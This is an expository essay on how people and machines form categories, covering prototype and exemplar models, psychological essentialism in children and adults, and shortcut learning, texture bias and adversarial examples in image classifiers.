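Typicality ratings aren't evidence for prototypes over exemplars either. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that an item is typical when its total similarity to the stored members is high. Language models now reproduce people's typicality ratings too, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, although they weren't built with a special mechanism for forming prototypes.

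Many researchers now think that people use more than one method. In RULEX, a model that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley proposed in 1994, the learner looks for a simple rule and memorises the exceptions. Different people may settle on different rules, which makes group averages hard to interpret. If half of a group sorts by shape and half by colour, the group's average answers look as if everyone had judged overall similarity. Prototype models seem to describe people best early in learning and when the categories are large and clearly different, while exemplar models seem to describe them best when the categories are small and easily confused.

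Other researchers have proposed two systems, one that tests rules and one that gradually builds associations, and have linked them to different parts of the brain. Nosofsky and Johansen reply that a single exemplar system can reproduce many of the results that seemed to require rules or prototypes, provided that attention and sensitivity change with the task. This makes the exemplar model simpler than a two-system account, but harder to refute. If similarity can change with every task, the model needs independent evidence of how it changes, such as the evidence from the coloured patches.

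To build a mixed model of Shepard's task, Lake and colleagues trained a network in the same two stages as for the number game, first on a model that prefers short rules and then on the answers of younger and older adults. The network predicted other people's answers better than the rule model alone did, and much better than a network trained only on human answers. After 16 trials, it relied more on one-feature rules than the original rule model did, especially when it modelled younger adults. Short rules therefore seem a good starting point for describing how people do this task, but the comparison didn't include an exemplar model.

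Almost all of this work used simple items whose features the experimenter had chosen. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught beginners to sort photographs of rocks into geologists' categories. An exemplar model that used a large set of features describing the rocks accounted well overall for which rocks people classified correctly.

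In a larger test in 2020, by contrast, simple prototype models could do about as well as exemplar models when both used features taken from image-recognition systems, including neural networks. Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths compared the models on more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 photographs in ten categories, one of which was horses. A likely reason for the result is that a network trained to recognise horses already places most horse photographs close together, so even an average describes them well. The choice between an average and stored examples then matters less than which features are used.

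## What makes a horse a horse, and do people sort by it?

An average horse, or a set of remembered ones, records what horses have been like so far, but it doesn't explain why people are so confident about animals they haven't seen. Rips (2001), in *Necessity and Natural Categories*, compares lions with things in offices that weigh between 40 and 50 pounds. Someone who took an inventory might find that most of the office things are beige and rectangular. She still wouldn't think that Calvin would be beige if he weighed 45 pounds and stepped into an office, though she might well think that he would be tawny if he were a lion.

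One appealing explanation is that lions share an underlying nature that makes them tawny, while 45-pound things in offices share no such nature. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether animal species have one. Psychologists study whether people believe that species do, and people could believe this even if it were false.

### Essential and accidental properties

A brown horse dyed black is still a horse, and so is a lame horse that a vet has cured. Colour and lameness are accidental properties, which a thing can gain or lose without leaving its kind. An essential property is one that a thing must have to belong to its kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Kinds*, essentialists define the essence of a kind as a property, or set of properties, that is necessary and sufficient for membership.

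All horses can share a property that isn't essential to being a horse. Every horse so far was born on Earth, but a foal born on a space station would be a horse too. Examples can at most show a learner what the horses she has seen have in common, not which of those properties a horse could lack.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished real essences from nominal essences. A thing's real essence is the hidden constitution that produces its observable qualities. *Insides and essences* (Gelman and Wellman, 1991) quotes Locke's description of it as "the very being of anything, whereby it is what it is". A nominal essence is the set of qualities that people have collected under a name, such as yellow, heavy and malleable for gold. The rule "hoofed, maned and unstriped" would be a nominal essence for "horse". Locke thought that people sort things by nominal essences because they don't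 know the real ones.

### Twin Earth

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a natural kind word such as "gold" or "tiger" refers to depends on the kind's real essence, even when nobody who uses the word knows what that essence is. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, which he called XYZ. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017) note that the standard answer among philosophers is that this liquid isn't water.

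In Putnam's argument, speakers on Earth point to the liquid in a river, call it "water", and intend the word to cover whatever is the same liquid. Putnam held that being the same liquid depends on underlying structure. The samples on Earth are H₂O, so the word has only ever applied to H₂O. This was true even in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could then have had the same thoughts and used the same tests for "water" while talking about different liquids.

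Kripke reasoned the same way about animals. If explorers found creatures that looked exactly like tigers but had the insides of reptiles, those creatures wouldn't be tigers. And if it turned out that an optical illusion had always made three-legged tigers look four-legged, people would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that tigers don't exist.

Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other people could tell the difference and he was using their word. In the same way, a child can use "horse" to mean only horses if she would let a vet correct her.

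On this account, the first labelled examples determine what the word refers to, as well as providing evidence about a rule that people may take centuries to discover. But this again raises an old difficulty, which philosophers call the qua problem. An Arabian is a sample of Arabians, of horses, of mammals and of animals, and the members of each group may well share some underlying nature. "The same kind as this" doesn't determine which group the speaker means, so she needs some idea of that beforehand. Kuukkanen describes a related challenge from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who doubted that essences can fix what a kind word refers to. Kuhn proposed that sets of similar and dissimilar things fix it, which gives contrasting examples a larger role than they have in Putnam's account.

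### Why biologists doubt that horses have an essence

Kripke and Putnam's account works best for chemistry. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* gives the example of oxygen, whose atomic structure explains how it reacts and, on the traditional view, also determines which atoms are oxygen. Oxygen atoms are exactly those with eight protons.

Biologists have found nothing inside horses that defines them the way eight protons define oxygen. Domestic horses normally have 64 chromosomes, but a mare born without one of her two X chromosomes has 63, the same number as a mule. Przewalski's horses, the wild horses of Mongolia, have 66, and they can have fertile foals with domestic horses. Individual genes also vary from horse to horse, and a mutation can alter any of them in the next foal. Species change gradually, so there was no first generation in which a horse essence appeared.

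Many biologists therefore define a species by how its members are related. On this view, a horse is an animal that belongs to a certain interbreeding population, or to a certain branch of the family tree. Neither is an intrinsic property, one that an animal has regardless of what else exists. If ancestry determines species, an animal on another planet could match an Arabian horse molecule for molecule and still not be a horse, because it evolved separately. The offspring of two horses would be a horse even if it looked unlike any animal seen before.

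Devitt (2023) disagrees, and defends the view that species have essences that are at least partly intrinsic. A family tree may determine which animals are horses, but it doesn't explain how a foal grows hoofs. That explanation has to include something inside the foal, largely its genes. This is a good reason to think that horses' insides affect what they are like, but a weaker reason to think that all horses and only horses share one inner property, since different horses could grow hoofs in slightly different ways, and donkeys grow them in much the same way as horses.

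In the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an alternative, describing many natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together for causal reasons. Horses usually have hoofs, manes, grinding teeth and a gallop. These traits occur together because horses descend from common ancestors, breed with one another and develop from similar genes. No single trait has to be present in every horse, and some animals may be borderline cases.

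The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls an account of this sort more plausible than strict essences for most kinds. It contrasts such clusters with the category of round, green things, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. These have nothing else in common, so a discovery about one is no guide to the others. Boyd's account can explain why someone would expect a new lion to be tawny without expecting a new office object to be beige. The properties of lions have shared causes that will probably affect the next lion too. A prototype lists which properties occur together, but not why they do.

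### What appearance can't settle

A program that gets only a description of how each animal looks can't tell a horse from a perfect lookalike, such as the animal from the other planet, just as no rule about the four features could tell the polo pony from the cow. In Mitchell's terms, the target isn't a function of the features. If 10 in every 1,000 animals that fit a certain description are lookalikes, even the best possible program will misclassify 10 of those 1,000, however many examples it has seen.

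Better features can reduce this error. A blood test would distinguish a horse from a robot in a horse's skin. But if being a horse depends on ancestry, even a complete DNA sequence wouldn't exclude the molecule-for-molecule copy. The program would need a record of where each animal came from.

There may be no perfect horse lookalikes in practice, in which case sorting by appearance gives the same answers as sorting by ancestry. People also dispute what a trained program's answer "horse" refers to when the two methods agree.

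### Beliefs about hidden natures

In 1989 Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed that people act as if things had essences, whether or not they do. Psychologists call the belief in essences psychological essentialism. Someone who holds it thinks that horses share something hidden that makes them horses and causes their visible features, but may not know what it is. Medin and Ortony described the essence as a placeholder that someone else might fill in. In her 2025 review *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman compares the study of these beliefs to the search for planets around other stars. Psychologists detect a belief in essences only by its effects on other judgments, just as astronomers detect many such planets only by their pull on a star.

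Frank Keil ran some of the best-known tests in the 1980s. He told children that a doctor had altered a horse so that it had stripes and ate wild grasses like a zebra, then asked what the animal was now. Rips reports that children came to discount such changes between kindergarten and second grade, and kept improving until at least fourth grade. Even kindergartners weren't fooled by a zebra costume or by stripes that would wash off in the rain. In another story, retold in JoVE's *categories and inductive inferences*, a raccoon gets a white stripe and implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk.

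Rips notes that older children who deny that a horse can become a zebra in this way accept that a coffee pot can become a bird feeder. Their answers therefore depend on whether the thing is an animal or a manufactured object, as well as on their age.

Gelman and Wellman found some awareness of hidden features in younger children. They showed children six sets of pictures, such as a pig, a piggy bank and a cow, and asked which of the other two looked most like the pig and which had the same kind of insides. Three-year-olds averaged 7.0 correct answers out of 12, only slightly better than the 6 expected from guessing, and four-year-olds averaged 8.8. In a separate test, four- and five-year-olds usually said that a dog without its blood and bones would no longer be a dog, but that a dog without its fur still would be.

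Adults often name something more scientific. In *Defining features of natural kinds and artifacts* (Barton and Komatsu, 1989), people read about animals whose appearance conflicted with their chromosomes. They judged that an animal with horse chromosomes was a horse whatever it looked like, and that a horse whose chromosomes had changed was no longer one. Biologists can't find a chromosome pattern that determines in every case whether an animal is a horse, but people can believe one exists without being able to describe it.

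### Rips's mutated creatures

A painted horse is an easy case because only its coat has changed. Rips published a harder case in 1989, in which toxic waste turns a bird-like creature into something that looks and acts like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like young. In other stories, the creature changes naturally as it grows up, as when young bird-like "sorps" mature into insect-like "doons".

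People rated the creatures on a scale that can be read as running from 1 for the original category to 10 for the new one. After the accident, the creatures scored 7.1 for which category they were more typical of, but 4.5 for which they were more likely to belong to. In the stories about growing up, the young form scored 3.2 for typicality, close to the category it looked like, but 5.8 for membership. Psychologists widely cited these results as evidence that people think something deeper than appearance makes an animal what it is.

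Both membership scores are close to 5.5, the middle of the scale. In *Metamorphosis*, Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007) asked whether everyone was unsure or firm but opposite opinions had cancelled each other out. They also wanted to separate two beliefs that could produce Rips's results. A strict essentialist thinks that an animal's kind depends on something it inherits and passes on, so a creature with bird-like young is still a bird. Other people may hold a view like Boyd's, that an animal's kind depends on the internal processes that produce its looks and behaviour. On this view, if the waste has changed those processes enough, the bird has become an insect, whatever its young are like.

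In the first experiment, 32 Princeton students read 16 short stories. One is about a brown animal that "looked and acted just like a horse". Over time it develops black and white stripes and comes to look and act like a zebra, but its young are like horses. The change resulted from toxic contamination in half of each student's stories and from natural development in the other half. The students rated some animals as they were before the change and others as they were after it, for both typicality and category membership.

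The main result matched Rips's. After contamination, the animals scored 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership. But twelve students consistently said that contamination had changed what the animal was, and the other twenty said it hadn't. Rips's second result didn't recur, because the students gave the young forms an average of 3.0 for membership. They mostly thought that a young animal belonged to the category it looked like.

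Hampton and colleagues suspected that people who answer two similar questions about every story feel they should give different answers. So in the second experiment, each of 48 new students answered only one question. Some rated typicality, some rated which kind the animal was more likely to be, and some rated which kind it was "more of". The gap between typicality and membership disappeared. After contamination, 87 of the 128 membership judgments put the animal in its new category.

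In the third experiment, 93 students at the University of Georgia chose one category for each animal before the change and one after it. After the change, they chose the new category 84% of the time, and those whose stories left out the animal's offspring did so 95% of the time. Hampton and colleagues had expected such a direct question to make people reluctant to say that an animal had changed its kind.

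The table shows how many people followed each pattern, leaving out those who rated only typicality.

| What decides the animal's kind | First experiment | Second experiment | Third, young mentioned | Third, young left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It changes whenever looks and behaviour change | 12 | 19 | 37 | 46 |
| It never changes, and matches the original form | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Contamination doesn't change it, and a growing animal belongs with its adult form | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
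| Natural growth changes it, but contamination doesn't | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No clear pattern | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 32 | 46 | 47 |

Rips had predicted the pattern in the third row, where a tadpole already counts as a frog. Only 7 of the 110 people whose stories mentioned the young answered that way. Strict essentialist answers of any sort were a majority only in the first experiment, where people also rated typicality on the same page. Mentioning the young seems to have been the main reason for such answers, since nearly all of these answers disappeared when the stories left the young out.

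The majority's reasoning is less clear. Hampton and colleagues argue that most of them inferred a change inside the animal from the change in its behaviour. One student wrote, "Ability to make a web is the key to an animal being a spider". In the first experiment, ten of the twelve people who went by looks and behaviour also mentioned the animal's young or the cause of the change at least some of the time. But in the second experiment, about half of such people mentioned only looks and behaviour. Some may just have been choosing the most useful name, though Hampton and colleagues doubt it. The stories may have encouraged that choice of name, because the animal is described only as looking and acting like a horse, never as *being* one.

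These results don't contradict Keil's. Someone who thinks that inner processes make an animal what it is will still call a painted horse a horse, because paint doesn't change those processes. Calling it a horse shows that people look beyond the surface, but not that they believe in an unchanging essence.

### Can people do without essences?

In 2000 the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that a more modest belief explains the results of most of these experiments. On his minimal account, people think that something about being a zebra causes stripes, but they needn't think it is an essence. A child who hears that a doctor added the stripes knows that they didn't arise in the usual way, so the stripes are no longer a reason to call the animal a zebra.

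Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001), in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts*, reply that even young children have ideas about what the something is. When four-year-olds heard that someone had taken a seed from an apple and planted it among flowers, they usually predicted an apple tree, although nobody had called it an apple seed. Ahn and colleagues add that people prefer to group things by a shared underlying cause than by surface features, which Strevens's account doesn't predict. The account also doesn't explain why a costume is the wrong sort of cause for stripes. They think Strevens has to credit children with ideas about biology to explain that.

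Ahn and colleagues' objections are reasonable, but they use "essence" loosely. They count anyone who thinks that an animal's biology defines its identity as believing in an essence, even if that person couldn't use it to say which animals belong to a category. Hampton and colleagues' strict essentialist believes much more than this, so the two sides have little left to disagree about.

People can also see a category as having a real structure without believing that its members share an inner nature. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented social group, using general statements like "Boys like blue". The youngest children concluded that the group's members had learned to be that way. Older children gave a biological or a social explanation depending on which traits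 they had heard about. The result shows that children don't always infer an essence when they hear a kind described in general terms, though they may think differently about animals.

Water is a test of whether people sort by an essence they can name. In 1994 Barbara Malt asked people how much H₂O various liquids contain and whether those liquids are water. People estimated that tea is 91% H₂O and swamp water 69%, yet they were more willing to call the swamp water "water". Strevens took this as evidence against the view that people classify liquids by their essence. Ahn and colleagues answer that "water" has a broad sense, which covers swamp water, and a narrow one, which means the pure substance. Tea is mostly water in the narrow sense, but that doesn't make it a kind of water, just as a brick building isn't a kind of brick. This answer explains tea fairly well, but it means accepting that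 people don't decide what is water in the broad sense by how much H₂O it contains.

Tobia and colleagues found a similar result for Twin Earth. People apply two criteria when judging whether the other planet's liquid is water, one based on its deeper causal properties and one not. The two criteria give opposite answers, and the context affects which one people use. The pattern held for a real case involving genetically modified organisms, and among graduate students at elite universities.

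Putnam's argument relied on readers sharing his judgment about the case, so it matters if many don't, even though a defender can reply that what "water" refers to doesn't depend on majority opinion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie raises a further worry. If people tend to believe in essences anyway, philosophers' intuitions about Twin Earth may come from that tendency, and would then be poor evidence that kinds really have essences.

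### Being told the kind and having to find it

Other experiments tested what children infer from an animal's category. Gelman (1988), in *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, describes how she and Ellen Markman showed children a tropical fish that breathes underwater and a dolphin that comes up for air. The children then saw a shark that looked like the dolphin, heard that it was a fish, and had to say how it breathes. Four-year-olds usually said that it breathes like the tropical fish. They made similar inferences when the experimenters used two words for one category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and often when there were no labels.

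Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues suspected that a shared label just makes two things seem more alike. They taught children two categories of invented creatures, "ziblet" and "flurp", that differed in the ratio of buttons to fingers, and gave no labels during the test. The children mostly went by overall similarity and ignored the category. Gelman answers in her 2025 review that the ratio rule was unfamiliar and hard to use. When a single feature marked the category and the task was easier, children did rely on the category. Both results seem sound, and they suggest that children use a category to make predictions if they can easily tell what belongs to it.

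In most of these studies, an adult had already done the sorting. Gelman notes that children can make sophisticated inferences when someone tells them what a thing is, but have much more trouble when they must categorise it themselves, and then typically go by superficial features such as shape. An ambiguous animal gives conflicting clues, and a child may not know enough to weigh them. The labels in the experiments came from an adult the child trusted, which is close to the reliance on experts that Putnam described. A child can therefore pick out horses in a field by their shape and still believe a vet who tells her that the striped one is a horse.

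## What does an image classifier pick up from photographs labelled horse?

Unlike a child, an image classifier gets only photographs and labels, so anything in the photographs that correlates with the label can become part of its rule. The photographer's tag in the earlier version-space example comes from a real case, one of the best known in machine learning, which people often retell incorrectly.

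### The tagged horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in twenty categories, which researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photographs have a source tag, a small copyright notice at the bottom or bottom left. For almost a decade, nobody noticed the correlation between these tags and the horse label. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported it, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined it in more detail.

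Both teams compared two classifiers. The older design, a Fisher-vector classifier, describes the edges in many small patches of a picture and records how the patches differ from 256 typical patterns. It does this for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quarters, then multiplies each resulting number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The other classifier was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and then on PASCAL photographs.

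The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45% average precision on horses, and the network scored 81.60%. A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every photograph with a horse above every photograph without one. Judging by these scores, the two had learned "horse" about equally well.

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which parts of a picture mattered. This method passes the final score for "horse" back through the classifier step by step, dividing it in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit's share of the score is 8, and it received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 6 and 2. Each pixel ends up with a share, which a heatmap shows as a colour. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was brightest over the tag in the bottom left corner.

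Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. Only the older classifier had learned the tag, though retellings often say that a neural network did. The deep network had probably learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrels (chestnut horses), before it was trained on the tagged photographs.

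The network did pick up a different flaw in the data. It could take only square pictures, so the researchers padded the others by repeating the pixels along their edges. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network treated this as a sign of an aeroplane. Padding the pictures in another way strongly affected its answers.

A tag on a fifth of the horse pictures can't by itself explain a score of 80%. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a computer to group the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps by similarity, and found four strategies for "horse":

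- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a tag in an upright picture
- detecting a tag in a wide picture
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

In the version-space example, one rule had to cover every horse, but a classifier that adds up evidence can use the tag in some pictures and a hurdle in others. The test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags and hurdles, so relying on these cues raised the test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

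### Would the heatmap have shown the tag anyway?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bright spot on a heatmap is direct evidence of what a classifier uses. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three.

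Each score below is an AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
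| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row clearly used the watermark. They had the highest score of all, 0.92, when the watermark was associated with dogs, but scored only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the watermark equally common on both animals scored the same on all three tests.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five ways of making them, including two versions of relevance propagation with the settings that Lapuschkin's team had used. The watermarked area got about twice the average importance when a watermark was present, whichever collection a network had been trained on. Whether the watermark was associated with dogs in training or appeared equally on both animals explained only 2–3% of the variation in its importance. It got even more importance in heatmaps for networks trained without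 any watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained classifier, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps mostly show what stands out in a picture. They tested one kind of neural network and no Fisher-vector classifier. They also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against "dog", though that information might have helped tell the networks apart. Still, the heatmaps highlighted a watermark even for a network that had no reason to use it, so a heatmap alone can't show that another classifier relies on a tag.

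The deep network's heatmap didn't highlight the tag on the horse pictures, but this is at most limited evidence that the heatmaps are reliable. Lapuschkin's team used a different version of relevance propagation for each classifier, so the difference between the classifiers' heatmaps may come partly from the method.

Cutting out the tag or pasting it into other pictures gives much better evidence, because it changes the tag and checks how the classifier responds. Cutting out a tag could conceivably confuse a classifier in some other way, but it is hard to see why pasting one onto a picture of a car would produce "horse" unless the classifier had linked the tag with horses. These tests used example pictures, so they show that the tag can determine the answer, but not how often it does. They support the claim that the classifier uses the two strategies involving the tag, while the evidence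 that it uses the hurdles comes mainly from heatmaps.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are on the training examples. If a tag and a mane both tend to appear with the label "horse", relying more on either one reduces the loss, even though only the mane is part of the horse.

A tag is also easier to learn than a horse because it looks much the same each time and appears in roughly the same place, while horses differ in colour, pose and the direction they face. The Fisher-vector classifier had a separate set of numbers for the bottom left quarter of the picture, which made lettering there particularly easy to use. A bias towards simple rules may help neural networks generalise, but it can also lead them to shortcuts, because a rule about a tag is simpler than one about horses.

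Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the mathematics for linear networks, whose output is just a weighted sum of the inputs. They divide what a network learns into separate patterns. The remaining error for each pattern shrinks in proportion to

e^(−*ηλt*),

where *t* is the training time, *η* is the step size, and *λ* is larger for patterns that are strong in many of the training examples. Suppose *λ* is four times as large for the grass behind the horses as for the horses' outline. When the error for grass has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error for the outline is still at 32%.

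More training doesn't necessarily remove the imbalance. Suppose the training examples form groups, each scattered around its own average, and the averages have nothing in common. In Lim and colleagues' formula, the final weight of a group's pattern has the size

*w* = *πm* / (*s* + *πm*²),

where *π* is the group's share of the examples, *m* is the strength of its pattern, and *s* is how much examples vary within groups on average. If *m* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, a group with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.66 and a group with 5% gets 0.09. If the examples hardly vary, with *s* at 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98. The rarer pattern loses out because its few examples are hard to tell from ordinary variation, and real photographs vary a lot.

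This helps explain why a network can fit the unusual examples in its training set but fail on new ones like them. It may eventually label the few horses on sand correctly while still relying mainly on grass.

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label more accurately. In Waterbirds, a collection that researchers built to study the problem, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The background therefore gives the right label 95% of the time, although a rule based on the bird could always be right. Lim and colleagues found that in real collections of this kind, the shortcut predicted the label less well than the intended feature but was closer to the patterns that networks learn fastest.

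Earlier researchers had mainly attributed shortcuts to another tendency of training, that of placing the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts can persist even when training counteracts this tendency, so it can't be the only cause. Their proofs cover only linear networks and neatly grouped data, but they found similar behaviour in experiments with more complex networks, including ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

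### Cows on beaches

The usual example of a background shortcut is a cow on a beach, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The paper reports how a commercial image-labelling service labelled three photographs of cattle. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and its closest label for cattle in another seaside picture was "mammal".

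Those three pictures are only an illustration. In the study itself, Beery and colleagues measured how well a classifier recognises wild animals in photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They used twenty cameras in the American Southwest, trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new locations. The mix of species was similar overall, but the error rose from 19% at the familiar locations to 41% at the new ones.

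They also cropped each picture to a box around the animal. This reduced the error to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so the background had made the task harder. But even with most of the background gone, the error was more than twice as high at new locations. Some background remains inside a box, and the lighting and cameras also differed between locations, so the results don't show that the network was recognising the scenery instead of the animals.

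These networks are old, but researchers still use the photographs. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the Serengeti to study how well classifiers perform in a new region.

### Texture and shape

A shortcut can also be a feature of the animal itself. In ordinary photographs, a classifier may be able to identify a zebra by its stripes or an elephant by its skin, even if it has learned nothing about the animal's overall shape.

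In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters. They used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape ("cat" in this example) 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, did so 22% of the time.

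The preference for texture came at least partly from the training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on copies of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, it chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Small details are surprisingly informative in ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right answer among its top five for 70% of them.

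For several years many researchers considered it settled that these networks rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out problems with the original test. The "texture" often included colours and recognisable pieces of shape, and it had an advantage because it covered the background as well as the object. Human participants in that test answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

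Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mostly disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a leg. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

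| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled than when they were smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. This is good evidence against a simple texture rule, but it doesn't show that texture was unimportant. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the fine texture in place, and shuffling adds false edges that may confuse a network. The other two networks' results show that better training can reduce the problem considerably.

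They also found that the most useful cue depends on the subject of the images. Networks trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. That makes sense if networks learn whichever cues predict the labels.

The original test also measures only a network's preference between shape and texture, not how well it recognises either. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, which gets the same "shape bias" as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. With clearer pictures and a different measure, they put ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. Their new collection has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly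 by texture, so the neutral result may not apply to other categories.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured networks' use of overall shape more directly. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same sixteen square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures, so it can't succeed by identifying the pieces alone.

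The best of the 86 networks tested came close to human scores. Two networks with similar designs and accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet scored 24% and 78% on the paired pictures. The higher-scoring one had learned from pictures with text. Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly raised the "shape bias" in the earlier work, made little or no difference here. A network can apparently become worse at using texture without becoming much better at seeing how an animal's parts fit together.

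### Changes that people can't see

People can notice tags, grass and stripes once they know to look for them, but classifiers can also respond to patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel it. With photographs, the change is often too small for a person to notice, so they still see a horse when the classifier labels the photograph "cow".

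Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of a photograph's million brightness values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Changing every value by 0.005 in whichever direction favours "cow" moves the total by 0.005 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.005. A deep network is more complicated, but someone with access to its weights can still calculate which way to change each pixel.

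Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this sensitivity, which many researchers regarded as a defect in the networks, comes from the data. On their account, photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can disrupt. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

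"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then used the network's wrong answers as the labels. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "horse". New networks trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Dogs labelled "horse" could hardly have taught a network to recognise real horses if the alterations had been meaningless noise.

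Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust features from a set of training pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the removed features had been useful. Networks trained separately can learn the same non-robust features, which helps explain why an altered picture that fools one network often fools others.

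These experiments are strong evidence that some adversarial changes exploit real regularities in the pictures, but they don't show that all do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) defends a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so some features share units. A small change aimed at one feature could then disturb others that share its units, even if the change matched nothing useful in the data.

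*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are less useful than ordinary features, because a network can't learn good general-purpose descriptions of pictures from them alone. This limits Ilyas and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute it, since a pattern can help with one set of labels and be of little use for anything else.

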